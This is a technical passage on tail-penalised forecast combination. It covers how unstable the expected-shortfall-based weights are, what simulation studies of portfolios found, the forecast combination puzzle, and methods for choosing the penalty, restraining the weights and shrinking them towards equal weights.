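| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | ES alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative variance of the weight | 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

At $\lambda = 1$, a forecaster therefore needs nearly three times as many periods to estimate the weights equally well. The extra noise brings no benefit in this example, because the true weights are the same with and without the penalty. *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) likewise warns that optimisation can turn small sampling errors into large changes in portfolio weights.

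### What one error can do

In the earlier example with ten periods, forecast A was off by 8 in period 10 and by at most 1 in every other period. If that one error had been 3 instead of 8, the combination's mean squared error would be $8.1w^2 - 14w + 7.6$, where $w$ is A's weight. Period 10 would still be the worst period as long as $w$ is at least 1/3, with a combined error of $2 + w$, and the best weight would be

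$$w = \frac{14 - 4\lambda}{16.2 + 2\lambda}.$$

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | A's weight if the error is 8 | A's weight if the error is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

One number out of twenty moves about a third of the total weight without a penalty and about half at $\lambda = 0.1$. Least squares is already sensitive to large errors, and the penalty increases that sensitivity.

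Whether this does harm depends on which record better represents future errors. Suppose the error of 8 was a fluke and future errors look like the altered record. The weights fitted to the original record then have a mean squared error of 2.5 without the penalty and 4.0 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Equal weights would give 2.6, and the best weights 1.6.

Now suppose that A does miss by 8 from time to time, but the record happens to contain only the error of 3. When A next misses by 8, the combination's squared error is 52 without the penalty and 49 with it. The penalty hardly helps, because the record contains no error that large.

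Ten periods are very few, of course. But a hundred periods at $\beta = 0.99$ also leave only one period in the tail.

### Experiments with portfolios

Researchers in finance have measured this instability with simulated returns, for which they know the best weights. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, considered $N$ assets with independent normal returns of equal variance, for which equal weights are best. They minimised ES alone over $T$ periods, allowing negative weights, and calculated how far the resulting portfolio's true ES exceeds the lowest possible ES. Their solution uses a method from statistical physics that lacks a rigorous proof for this problem, but it agreed with their simulations. The table gives the number of periods they require per asset.

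| True ES above the minimum by | $\beta = 0.70$ | $\beta = 0.90$ | $\beta = 0.95$ | $\beta = 0.975$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 33 | 47 | 72 |
| 10% | 14 | 17 | 24 | 35 |
| 25% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

For 100 stocks at $\beta = 0.975$, keeping the error to 10% requires 3,500 days of data, and keeping it to 5% requires 7,200 days, or nearly 29 years. Minimising the variance under the same assumptions would require only about 600 and 1,100 days. Lowering $\beta$ brings more observations into the tail, but even at 0.70, keeping the error to 5% requires more than twice as much data as it does for the variance.

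The normal distribution is also a favourable case. With 50 assets and $\beta = 0.975$, Caccioli and colleagues needed about 3.7 times as much data when returns followed a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom as when they were normal. When returns were normal, estimating ES from a fitted normal distribution reduced the 3,500 days to 682 and the 7,200 to 1,272.

With too few periods per asset, the problem has no solution. At $\beta = 0.975$, in the limit of many assets, this happens once $N/T$ exceeds a boundary very close to one half, and the boundary is lower for lower $\beta$. It happens because one asset, or some mixture of assets, may by chance have beaten another in every recorded period. Buying ever more of the winner and selling ever more of the loser then makes the ES in the sample arbitrarily negative. As $N/T$ approaches the boundary, the portfolio's ES in the sample falls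 to zero while its true ES grows without limit.

In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) used a smaller and more realistic problem. They took the means and covariances of five US stock indices, simulated 50 histories of monthly returns, and computed the minimum-ES and minimum-variance portfolios for each history. The table gives the range of ES over the 50 histories for normal returns at $\beta = 0.99$.

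| Months of data | Minimum variance: true ES | Minimum ES: true ES | Minimum ES: ES in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7–5.6% | 4.7–7.2% | 1.7–3.8% |
| 200 | 4.6–4.8% | 4.7–6.6% | 3.1–4.9% |
| 400 | 4.6–4.7% | 4.6–5.6% | 3.8–5.0% |

With 50 months of data, every minimum-ES portfolio had a sample ES below the lowest true ES of any of them. Minimising the variance produced a low true ES more reliably than minimising the sample ES. Optimisation widened the gap between true and sample ES but did not cause all of it, since sample ES was also somewhat too low for randomly chosen portfolios. A tail level of 0.99 is a severe test here, because the ES of 50 months of data is the loss in the worst month.

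Lim and colleagues then added a 5% chance each month of a shock to all five assets. In one version the random part of the shock was identical for every asset, so no choice of weights could reduce it. With 50 months of data, the true ES of the minimum-ES portfolios ranged from 22% to 111%, compared with 23% to 24% for minimum variance. In another version the shock had a power-law tail and hit some assets harder than others. Minimum variance was still slightly better with 50 months. With 200 months, however, the true ES of the minimum-ES portfolios ranged from 10.1% to 14.0%, compared with 9.7% to 17.6% for minimum variance. The advantage of minimising ES was larger with 400 months.

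The published version, *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), is subtitled "Coherent but fragile". That description is fair for short records, but the power-law results show that minimising ES can be worthwhile despite the noise when the tails contain useful information and there is enough data to learn it.

Goldberg and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They simulated standard normal returns on ten assets, chose the weights that minimised ES, and measured the angle between the estimated and true weights as vectors. Randomly chosen positive weights are about 35 degrees from the true weights on average. Over 100 repetitions with samples of 1,000 to 7,000 observations, the average angle for the estimated weights was well below 35 degrees.

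The two measures of error are closely related. For independent assets of equal variance, the true ES of a portfolio equals the minimum divided by the cosine of the angle. An angle of 35 degrees therefore corresponds to an ES 22% above the minimum, while the 5% standard of Caccioli and colleagues corresponds to 18 degrees. Goldberg and colleagues also had at least 100 observations per asset, enough to meet the 5% standard at $\beta = 0.975$. Their result is compatible with the discouraging ones because they had more data and a more lenient benchmark. They deliberately kept the problem this easy by optimising over a few broad market factors with daily histories going back to 1981, instead of hundreds of individual stocks.

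Ten forecasts with a hundred months of errors give ten periods per forecast, the same ratio as in the shortest histories that Lim and colleagues simulated. By Caccioli and colleagues' figures, weights chosen at that ratio by minimising ES alone at $\beta = 0.95$ would have a true ES between 20% and 25% above the minimum.

### What carries over to forecasts

The problem can lack a solution only when losses are signed and weights can be negative. This can easily happen when minimising the ES of the signed error $y - f$, because a forecast A that is always higher than forecast B has the lower loss in every period. A weight of 11 on A and −10 on B then makes each combined error lower than A's own by ten times the gap between the forecasts. Requiring non-negative weights prevents this, as does using squared error in the average term.

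Absolute and squared errors cannot fall below zero, and neither can their ES, so there is always a solution. Using them also takes slightly less data, because misses in both directions help to determine the weights. For minimising ES alone at $\beta = 0.95$, the large-sample calculation used earlier gives 47 periods for signed losses, as in the table, and about 37 for absolute errors. With squared error in both terms and $\lambda = 0.1$, about 13 periods per forecast are enough, compared with about 10 or 11 without a penalty.

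The remaining danger is fitting the few worst periods too closely. With $N$ forecasts there are $N-1$ free weights, which is generally enough to make the combined error exactly zero in any $N-1$ periods. Suppose three forecasts have independent ordinary errors with a standard deviation of 1, and two of the hundred recorded periods are crises. Forecast A missed by 8 and 4 in the crises, B by 4 and 8, and C by 5 both times. Weights of −2.5, −2.5 and 6 make the combined error zero in both crises.

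These weights would also raise the standard deviation of the ordinary errors to about 7, and the worst 2% of periods would then be ordinary ones. Minimising ES over that 2% therefore leads to a compromise, typically around −0.25, −0.25 and 1.5. Even with the compromise, ordinary errors are more than two and a half times as large as with equal weights. C gets the most weight only because its errors in two crises averaged 5 instead of 6. Requiring non-negative weights limits the increase in ordinary errors, but C still gets all the weight.

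### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights contain no estimation error, and they often produce better forecasts than estimated "optimal" weights. This is called the forecast combination puzzle, a name that *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) traces to a 2004 paper by Stock and Watson. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the error in estimating the weights from a limited sample.

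For two unbiased forecasts the argument takes a few lines. At the best weight $w^*$, the combined error is uncorrelated with the difference $e_1 - e_2$, since otherwise a small shift in the weight would reduce the variance. Any other fixed weight $w$ therefore adds

$$(w - w^*)^2\,\text{var}(e_1 - e_2)$$

to the variance of the combined error. For equal weights the added variance is $(\tfrac12 - w^*)^2\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2)$. For an estimated weight that is right on average and independent of the new errors, it is $\text{var}(\hat w)\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2)$ on average. Estimating the weight is thus worthwhile only if the best weight is more than one standard error away from a half.

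Suppose the forecast errors are uncorrelated and the best weight is 0.55. Estimated weights then need about 100 periods to match the mean squared error of equal weights. With a tail penalty of $\lambda = 1$ at $\beta = 0.95$ and normal errors, they need almost 290 periods.

In *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues drop the assumption that the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts. The combination can then be biased even if each forecast is unbiased, and it is not guaranteed to beat equal weights or even the individual forecasts. They also ran a simulation modelled on one by Smith and Wallis, with two forecasts, 30 past observations and a million repetitions. When the true best weights were equal, estimating them raised the variance of the combined forecast's error by 3% to 4%. When the first forecast deserved less weight, estimated weights did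 as well as equal weights if its estimated weight averaged 0.27, and lowered the variance by about 16% if it averaged 0.19.

Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations between forecast errors and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues, such weights never did more than about 1% worse than equal weights, and they kept most of the gain in the most unequal case. The counterpart for a tail penalty is to weight each forecast in proportion to 1/ES. These weights would also be more stable, but they ignore joint failures such as those in the earlier example of the model, the market price and the survey.

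Estimation error may not fully explain the forecast combination puzzle. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) distinguish between combining to match the best single forecast and combining to beat all of them, and argue that using a method without regard to the goal can cause the puzzle. Their remedy includes the simple average as one of the candidate forecasts. According to Wang and colleagues, Elliott put bounds on the possible gain from optimal weights and found that it is often too small to make up for the estimation error.

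Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* that, in large samples, estimating the weights adds no variability to a combination's performance "at first order", and that the variability comes from estimating the individual models. They present this as opposed to the analysis of Claeskens and colleagues, but the two results are easier to reconcile than that suggests. The criterion is flat near its minimum, so a weight error of size $1/\sqrt{T}$ raises it by only about $1/T$. This increase disappears from a first-order analysis but is still 3% or 4% with 30 observations. A smooth criterion with a tail penalty is also flat near its minimum, although the increase is a larger multiple of $1/T$.

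### Unstable weights and bad forecasts

Estimated weights can vary widely with little effect on the accuracy of the combined forecast. Suppose two forecasts each have an error variance of 1, and the forecaster estimates the weights by least squares from 100 periods. If the errors are uncorrelated, the standard error of the weight is 0.05. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard error is 0.31, so estimates below 0.2 or above 0.8 are common. Yet estimating the weights increases the expected variance of the combined error by only about 1% in both cases. Two highly correlated forecasts are nearly interchangeable, which makes their weights hard to estimate but also means that errors in the weights matter little.

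Estimated weights should therefore not be read as a ranking of the forecasters. The effect of different weights on accuracy can also be very hard to detect. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasts for which the best weight was 0.25 and tested whether estimated weights were more accurate than equal ones. They fitted the weights on half of each sample and ran the test on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the test detected the difference less than half the time.

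Unstable weights can still matter in the tail. Two forecasts may be nearly identical in ordinary periods and then miss by 4 and 10 in a crisis. A weight of 0.8 on the better one gives a combined error of 5.2, while a weight of 0.2 gives 8.8. Comparing the combined forecasts that different weights produce, in both ordinary and bad periods, can show whether the instability matters.

Unstable weights can also make published forecasts jump for no reason that the forecaster can explain. They can make the combination rely briefly on one source, which is a problem if that source stops reporting.

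### Checking how stable the weights are

The quickest check is to leave out each tail period in turn and solve the weighting problem again. The results for the original ten-period example follow.

| Period left out | A's weight, $\lambda = 0$ | A's weight, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Any one of periods 1 to 9 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Period 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Without period 10, the penalty raises A's weight instead of lowering it, because B now has the larger errors. If bad periods come in spells, it is better to leave out a whole spell, since removing a single quarter from a recession leaves neighbouring quarters with similar errors in the sample.

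A block bootstrap shows more fully how unstable the weights are. One draws blocks of consecutive periods at random, with replacement, and joins them until the new record is as long as the original. The errors of all the forecasts in a given period have to stay together, or the resampling destroys the information about joint failures. The blocks should be at least as long as a typical bad spell, and longer than any overlap between forecast periods. Solving the weighting problem for several hundred such records shows the spread of each weight, and applying each set of weights to the original data shows the spread of the losses.

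A histogram of the weights is more informative than their standard deviation. Resampling single periods leaves any given period out of about 37% of the new records, or 35% if there are only ten periods. If one period largely determines the weights, they form separate clusters. In the ten-period example at $\lambda = 0.1$, A's weight is usually around 0.9 in records without period 10 and around 0.3 or lower in the rest. The bootstrap still understates the uncertainty in the weights, as it did for ES in short samples.

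To see how far the penalty would move the weights by chance, one can also simulate normal errors with mean zero and the same covariance matrix and record length as the real ones, then fit the weights with and without the penalty. For these errors, the true weights are the same with and without the penalty, so any gap between the fitted weights is noise. For two uncorrelated forecasts of equal quality, a hundred periods and $\lambda = 1$ at $\beta = 0.95$, this gap has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so if the penalty moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.55 on similar real data, the change is probably noise.

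Forecasters who update their weights regularly can also track turnover, the share of the total weight that changes hands at each update:

$$\text{turnover}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_{i,t} - w_{i,t-1}|.$$

Weights estimated without the penalty also change over time, so their turnover is a useful baseline. With a rolling estimation window, the dates of the largest jumps are worth checking. Some jumps will occur when a bad period enters the window, which is a response to new information, and others when an old bad period drops out. In the ten-period example, dropping period 10 would move about 60% of the weight in one step, without any new information about either forecast.

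If one period decides the weights, it should stay in the record if it was a genuine failure that could recur. But it is still a single observation, and shrinking the weights towards equality is a way to take it into account without letting it alone determine them.

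## Choosing the tail level, the penalty strength and the limits on the weights

### The tail level

A forecaster who worries about the worst month in five years would ideally set $\beta$ at 59/60, or about 0.983. With 200 months of errors, that gives just over three tail observations. The table shows the number of tail observations for other choices. The brackets show the approximate standard error of ES as a share of its value, first for absolute errors from a normal distribution and then for absolute errors from a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom.

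| Tail level $\beta$ | $T = 50$ | $T = 200$ | $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 (11%, 25%) | 40 (5%, 13%) | 200 (2%, 6%) |
| 0.90 | 5 (12%, 33%) | 20 (6%, 17%) | 100 (3%, 7%) |
| 0.95 | 2.5 (14%, 45%) | 10 (7%, 23%) | 50 (3%, 10%) |
| 0.99 | 0.5 (no usable figure) | 2 (11%, 48%) | 10 (5%, 22%) |

These standard errors come from the large-sample formula, which is rough with fewer than about ten tail observations. They also assume fixed weights, but freely fitted weights for five forecasts can generally cancel the errors in any four periods, which is more periods than the tail contains at $T = 50$ and $\beta = 0.95$. A reasonable rule of thumb is to have at least ten tail observations and at least three per forecast. For five forecasts and 200 periods, this requires $\beta$ to be at most 0.925.

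A lower $\beta$ includes more periods, some of which the user may not care about. This does little harm if the sources that do badly in the worst 20% of periods also do badly in the worst 2%, but it can hide a source that rarely fails but makes very large errors when it does. In the ten-period example, forecast A missed by 8 once and by at most 1 otherwise, while B usually missed by 3. The ES of A's absolute errors is 8 at $\beta = 0.90$ and 4.5 at 0.80, against 3 for B at both levels. At $\beta = 0.50$, A's ES falls to 2.4, which makes A look like the safer forecast.

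The tail level can also change the weights considerably, though some of the change is noise. Pinar, Stengos and Yazgan (2017), in *Quantile forecast combination using stochastic dominance*, combined seven time-series models of exchange rates, choosing the weights that left the fewest errors above a threshold. For one-week forecasts of the yen in 2007–2009, a threshold model that switches between two regimes got 92% of the weight when the threshold was the median error of the simple average. When the threshold was the 95th percentile, a plain autoregression got 87%. But for 2010–2012, the autoregression's weight at the 95th percentile was under 2%. The best model for large errors is unlikely to have changed so completely between the two periods.

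The problem is therefore worth solving at two or three neighbouring levels. If the combined forecasts barely differ, the lowest level is the safest choice. Another option is to split the penalty equally among three levels, such as 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The criterion stays convex, and which periods count does not depend on a single threshold.

### The penalty strength

The value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of measurement when the average and the tail use different losses. Dividing each term by its value under equal weights removes this dependence:

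$$\frac{\text{mean loss}(w)}{\text{mean loss}(\text{equal})} + \lambda_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{\text{ES}(w)}{\text{ES}(\text{equal})}.$$

At $\lambda_{\text{rel}} = 1$, a 1% fall in ES offsets a 1% rise in the mean loss, both measured relative to their equal-weights values. In the ten-period example, equal weights have a mean squared error of 4.5 and an ES of 25, so $\lambda_{\text{rel}} = 1$ corresponds to $\lambda = 4.5/25 = 0.18$.

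One way to choose $\lambda$ is to consider how much harm bad periods do. A period in the tail counts $1 + \lambda/(1-\beta)$ times as much as one outside it. If an electricity company pays three times the usual price for emergency power after a large miss, a ratio of 3 is a natural choice, which gives $\lambda = 0.2$ at $\beta = 0.90$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 0.95$. If the loss is measured in money, however, it already includes the emergency price, and $\lambda$ should reflect only the company's dislike of risk.

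The user can also choose $\lambda$ from the frontier of mean loss against ES, whose slope at any point is $-\lambda$. The user decides how much the mean loss may rise and reads off the matching $\lambda$. For example, if the user of the ten-period forecasts accepts a mean squared error 5% above the minimum, the matching $\lambda$ is 0.063, which lowers A's weight from 0.52 to 0.38 and ES from 26.0 to 18.2.

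The frontier starts at $\lambda = 0$, where the mean loss is at its minimum, so a small change in the weights hardly raises the mean loss, while ES can fall in proportion to the change. For small $\lambda$ and a smooth criterion, the mean loss rises by about half of $\lambda$ times the fall in ES. This holds on the data used for fitting, though, and a frontier estimated from ten tail observations will usually show a larger fall in ES than occurs on new data.

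### Why validation is a noisy guide

Time-ordered validation is the usual way to tune a setting without judging it on the data used for fitting. One fits the weights to all periods up to some date, records the loss in the next period, then moves forward one period and repeats.

Forecasters cannot use validation to decide how much they should dislike large errors, because the $\lambda$ it selects depends on the scoring criterion. With enough data, $\lambda = 0$ will score best on mean loss, and a very large $\lambda$ will score best on ES alone. Forecasters have to fix the criterion first, for example as mean loss plus 0.1 times ES, and can then use validation to find the $\lambda$ in the fitting step that gives the best score. With a short record, that $\lambda$ may well be below 0.1, because the penalty makes the weights noisier.

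Even then, the scores depend on few observations. If two forecasts have independent normal errors of equal variance, equal weights give a true ES 2% lower than weights of 0.4 and 0.6. With 120 validation periods and $\beta = 0.95$, each ES estimate uses six periods, and a large-sample calculation gives a 29% chance that the unequal weights score better. With mean squared error, the chance is 14%. Reducing the chance to 5% with ES would take about 1,000 validation periods.

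Bayer (2017), in *Combining Value-at-Risk Forecasts Using Penalized Quantile Regression*, tuned a restraint on the weights in this way. He combined 17 models' daily forecasts of the 1% VaR for each of 30 large US stocks, and started validating after four years of data. The chosen strength of the restraint varied greatly with the data, but the absolute values of the resulting weights usually added up to around 0.8 across stocks and periods. For a tail-penalised combination, too, tuning one setting over a coarse grid is probably better than searching over $\beta$, $\lambda$ and a restraint at once.

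### Non-negative weights

Restraints on the weights add some bias but reduce noise. Nearly all the evidence on them concerns squared error, and of the studies of restraints discussed here, only Bayer's used a tail criterion. He minimised the asymmetric linear loss at the 1% level, with a free constant added to the combined forecast. By the identity given earlier for that loss, this is equivalent to taking the amount by which returns fall below the weighted forecasts and minimising the difference between its ES and its mean.

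The simplest restraint is

$$w_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

If the weights sum to one, requiring them to be non-negative keeps the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect of this condition with a result by Jagannathan and Ma. Minimising the variance with non-negative weights gives the same answer as reducing the variances and covariances of the forecasts that would otherwise have negative weights, then minimising without the condition.

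In the first section's example, the error standard deviations were 2 and 3, the correlation was 0.8, and the minimum-variance weights were 1.24 and −0.24. Requiring non-negative weights changes them to 1 and 0. Minimizing the variance without the constraint gives the same weights if the covariance is lowered from 4.8 to 4.0 and the second variance from 9 to 7.4. The constraint therefore has the same effect as assuming that the two forecasts' errors are less correlated than they were in the sample.

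With squared error and a tail penalty, the same result holds for a covariance matrix in which the tail periods count more. A few periods can dominate that matrix, so its high correlations are more likely to be due to chance. The constraint should therefore help more than it does without a penalty.

Requiring non-negative weights introduces bias when a forecast should have a negative weight. Zou and colleagues show that tighter constraints never improve the fit to past data. The same is true of a tail-penalised criterion, because the search covers fewer weights. They also discuss the constraint $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$, which suits a tail penalty badly because the allowed weights form the surface of a sphere and the problem is no longer convex.

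Bayer's results support using non-negative weights. Some of his forecasts were more than 99% correlated with each other, and from 2007 to 2014 unconstrained weights failed a standard check on VaR forecasts for more stocks than any other method. Weights that were non-negative and summed to one were among the methods that failed least often.

### Ridge and lasso terms

A ridge term adds $\gamma\sum_i w_i^2$ to the criterion, and a lasso term adds $\gamma\sum_i |w_i|$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the lasso term always equals $\gamma$ and has no effect. The ridge term pulls the weights towards equality, because

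$$\sum_i w_i^2 = \frac{1}{N} + \sum_i\Big(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2$$

whenever the weights sum to one.

A ridge term also prevents the jumps in the best weights that occur when both parts of the criterion use absolute error. In the ten-period example, A's best weight with the ridge term is $0.5 + (1.8 - 6\lambda)/(4\gamma)$, as long as this lies between 0.125 and 0.75.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
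|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's weight, no ridge term | 0.75 | 0.75 | anything from 0.125 to 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| A's weight, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

For squared error without a tail penalty, the ridge term has the same effect as adding $\gamma$ to every forecast's error variance. *Optimal and robust combination of forecasts via constrained optimization and shrinkage* (Roccazzella, Gambetti and Vrins, 2020) uses this equivalence to set $\gamma$ from the covariance matrix, without cross-validation. In a simulation and two economic applications, the resulting combinations beat the simple average and did at least as well as the best individual models. The method allows for noise in the covariances but not for the extra noise from a tail penalty, so its $\gamma$ is probably too small when a tail penalty is used.

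Bayer used the elastic net, which mixes the two terms:

$$\gamma\Big(\delta\sum_i|w_i| + \frac{1-\delta}{2}\sum_i w_i^2\Big), \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1.$$

His weights could be negative and did not have to sum to one, so the lasso part could set some of them to zero. The restrained combinations failed the checks least often overall. Lasso and the elastic net did better than ridge in the turbulent years 2007–2010, and ridge did better in the calmer years that followed.

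Bayer also proposes setting $\gamma$ so that the absolute weights add up to no more than 0.8, which avoids validation. His formula specifies the largest $\gamma$ that meets this limit, but any larger $\gamma$ also meets it, so a program should look for the smallest. The 0.8 limit should not be applied to ordinary forecasts, because their weights need to sum to one and adding a constant makes up for a lower sum only on average.

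### Shrinkage towards equal weights

One can also estimate the weights first and then move them part of the way to equality:

$$w_i^{\text{shrunk}} = \frac{s}{N} + (1-s)\,\hat w_i, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Because the penalised criterion is convex, its true value at the shrunk weights is at most $s$ times its value at equal weights plus $(1-s)$ times its value at the estimated weights. The shrunk weights therefore always do at least as well as the worse of the two.

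Blanc and Setzer (2020), in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, describe the choice of $s$ as a trade-off. Equal weights have no estimation variance but ignore the data, which causes bias, and "optimal" weights do the opposite. For two unbiased forecasts, let $b$ be the distance of the best weight from a half and $v$ the variance of the estimated weight. If the estimate is right on average, shrinking adds

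$$\big[s^2b^2 + (1-s)^2v\big]\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2)$$

to the lowest possible error variance. The best share is

$$s^* = \frac{v}{v+b^2}.$$

Suppose the best weight is 0.55 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.05, as with two uncorrelated forecasts and 100 periods. Then $s^*$ is 0.5. If errors are normal, a tail penalty with $\lambda = 1$ at $\beta = 0.95$ multiplies $v$ by about 2.9, which raises $s^*$ to 0.74. When neither $v$ nor $b^2$ is known well, going halfway is a good default because it beats both extremes unless $v$ or $b^2$ is more than three times the other.

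With more than two forecasts, a bootstrap can give a rough estimate of the share $s^*$. Let $D$ be the mean squared difference between the combined forecasts from the estimated weights and those from equal weights. Let $V$ be the same measure with weights fitted to resampled data in place of equal weights. The estimate is $V/D$, capped at 1.

Blanc and Setzer tested their squared-error formula on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The usual assumptions about the distribution of errors seemed to fail in that data, and shrinkage reliably beat both equal and optimal weights only when the assumptions held, for example after standardising the training data. A tail penalty depends even more on the shape of the distribution, so any formula for $s$ is only a starting point.

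Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give an exact condition for full shrinkage. Equal weights minimise the variance if every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, which means that each forecast's error has the same covariance with the error of the simple average. There is a similar condition for a tail penalty with squared error. Let $\bar e_t$ be the error of the simple average, and compute for each forecast

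$$g_i = \text{mean of } \bar e_t e_{i,t} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{mean of } \bar e_t e_{i,t} \text{ over the worst periods of the simple average}.$$

Equal weights are best if $g_i$ is the same for every forecast. Otherwise, weight should move towards the forecasts with a low $g_i$. In the ten-period example without a penalty, $g_i$ is 4.4 for A and 4.6 for B, so equal weights are nearly optimal. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the values are 8.4 and 5.6, and the whole change comes from period 10.

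Feng and colleagues estimated weights in one period and chose the share $s$ in a later one, using 13 predictors of US stock returns from 1996 to 2019. At a horizon of one month, $s$ was usually near 1, and the shrunk weights beat the historical average return even in some cases where equal and optimal weights both did worse than it. At 12 and 24 months, other versions of optimal weights did better. The gains were smaller when they extended the data to 2024. They chose $s$ by mean squared error, but the same approach works with a tail penalty because the criterion is convex in $s$. A coarse grid of values is therefore enough.

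The target need not be equal weights. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) pulls the weights towards prior weights $p_i$ that reflect past accuracy, using either $\sum_i (w_i - p_i)^2$ or $\sum_i p_i \log(1/w_i)$. The logarithmic version suits a tail penalty because it grows without limit as any weight approaches zero, so one crisis cannot eliminate a source.

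The other part of their criterion is less suitable because it gives less weight to forecasts far from the current consensus. They acknowledge that an outlying forecaster may have private information, and this may be the forecaster who foresees a crisis. Their method beat leading benchmarks on Walmart sales and on macroeconomic surveys, but its criterion has no tail term.

### Pooling tail data across targets

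A forecaster who predicts inflation in ten countries with the same sources can use one set of weights for all of them. After dividing each country's losses by the mean loss of equal weights there, one minimises

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\text{mean loss}_j(w) + \lambda\,\text{ES}_j(w)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the number of targets. Keeping a separate tail for each target prevents the most volatile one from supplying all the bad periods.

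Ten countries provide less than ten times as much information as one, because crises cross borders. If the excesses over VaR have a correlation of $r$ between any two targets, $J$ targets provide about as much information as $J/(1+(J-1)r)$ independent ones. At $r = 0.3$, ten countries are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. Pooling also assumes that a source that fails for one target is likely to fail for the others. A compromise is to estimate weights for each target and shrink them towards the pooled weights, which can serve as the prior weights in the formulas above. Bayer fitted each stock separately and found that the sum of the absolute weights was similar for all of them. This is some indirect evidence that the strength of a restraint may carry over between targets, even if the weights do not.

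### Asking for an improvement at every tail level

Stochastic dominance avoids the choice of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. Post, Karabatı and Arvanitis (2019), in *Robust optimization of forecast combinations*, look for weights that improve on a benchmark, such as equal weights, for every symmetric and convex loss function. This amounts to requiring

$$\text{mean of } [\,|e_{c,t}| - z\,]_+ \;\le\; \text{mean of } [\,|e_{\text{bench},t}| - z\,]_+ \quad \text{for every threshold } z \ge 0.$$

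The formula for ES as a minimum over thresholds implies that a combination meeting this condition has an ES of absolute errors no higher than the benchmark's at every tail level, and the converse also holds. Among the combinations that meet the condition, the method picks the one with the lowest mean loss.

The condition is so strict that only equal weights satisfy it in the ten-period example. Raising A's weight above a half increases the largest error, and lowering it below a half increases the mean absolute error. The method therefore doesn't help a user who would accept a higher mean loss for a smaller tail. It is also still affected by noise in the tail, because at the highest thresholds the condition compares little more than the single worst error of each combination. The method allows a small slack in every inequality, which shrinks as the sample grows.

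The working version, *Robust Optimization of Forecast Combinations* (2018), reports a simulation where the method behaved much like shrinkage. With two equally good forecasts and 30 periods, half of the ordinary least-squares weights for the first forecast fell outside 0.41 to 0.60. With the dominance condition, at least 80% of the weights were exactly 0.50. When the best weight was one third, the median weight was 0.44 with 100 periods and 0.34 with 1,000.

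Their main application combined seven forecasts of daily changes in the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, and set the weights using the previous 250 days. From 1994 to 2017, minimising the mean absolute error beat equal weights, with an average improvement of 3.55 standard errors. Adding the dominance condition raised this to 4.92. But in 2007–2008 neither version beat equal weights, and the unrestricted weights were worse at forecasting large rises in the index. The study shows that the condition steadies the weights, but it scored mean errors and did not report ES, so it does not show whether the condition reduces the tail of the errors.

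Computing time is another drawback, because the number of variables grows with the square of $T$. Minimising the mean squared error under the condition typically took 3 seconds with 250 periods and over 14 minutes with 1,000.

Pinar and colleagues use a different kind of dominance, which counts the errors above a threshold and ignores their size. They also choose separate weights for each threshold, so the result need not be better at every threshold. Counting errors makes the problem non-convex and has the same main fault as VaR. They tested their weights on 104 weeks of new data for one exchange rate. Their weights left four errors above the highest threshold, compared with five for equal weights.

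### Guarding against distributions near the sample

Distributionally robust methods keep a tail criterion but evaluate it under the worst distribution close to the data. Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance one must move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Moving the points allows for crises worse than any on record, which the reweighting behind ordinary ES does not.

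Al Taha and Bitar solve a general estimation problem with a semidefinite programme. For combination weights and squared error there is a simpler formula. If the error vectors may move by a distance of up to $r$, the worst case puts all the movement into the tail periods, which allows a shift of $r/\sqrt{1-\beta}$ in each. The highest possible ES is then

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{ES}_\beta(w)} + \frac{r}{\sqrt{1-\beta}}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\right)^2.$$

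The second term is smallest for equal weights, so this kind of robustness is another pull towards equality, which gets stronger as $\beta$ rises.

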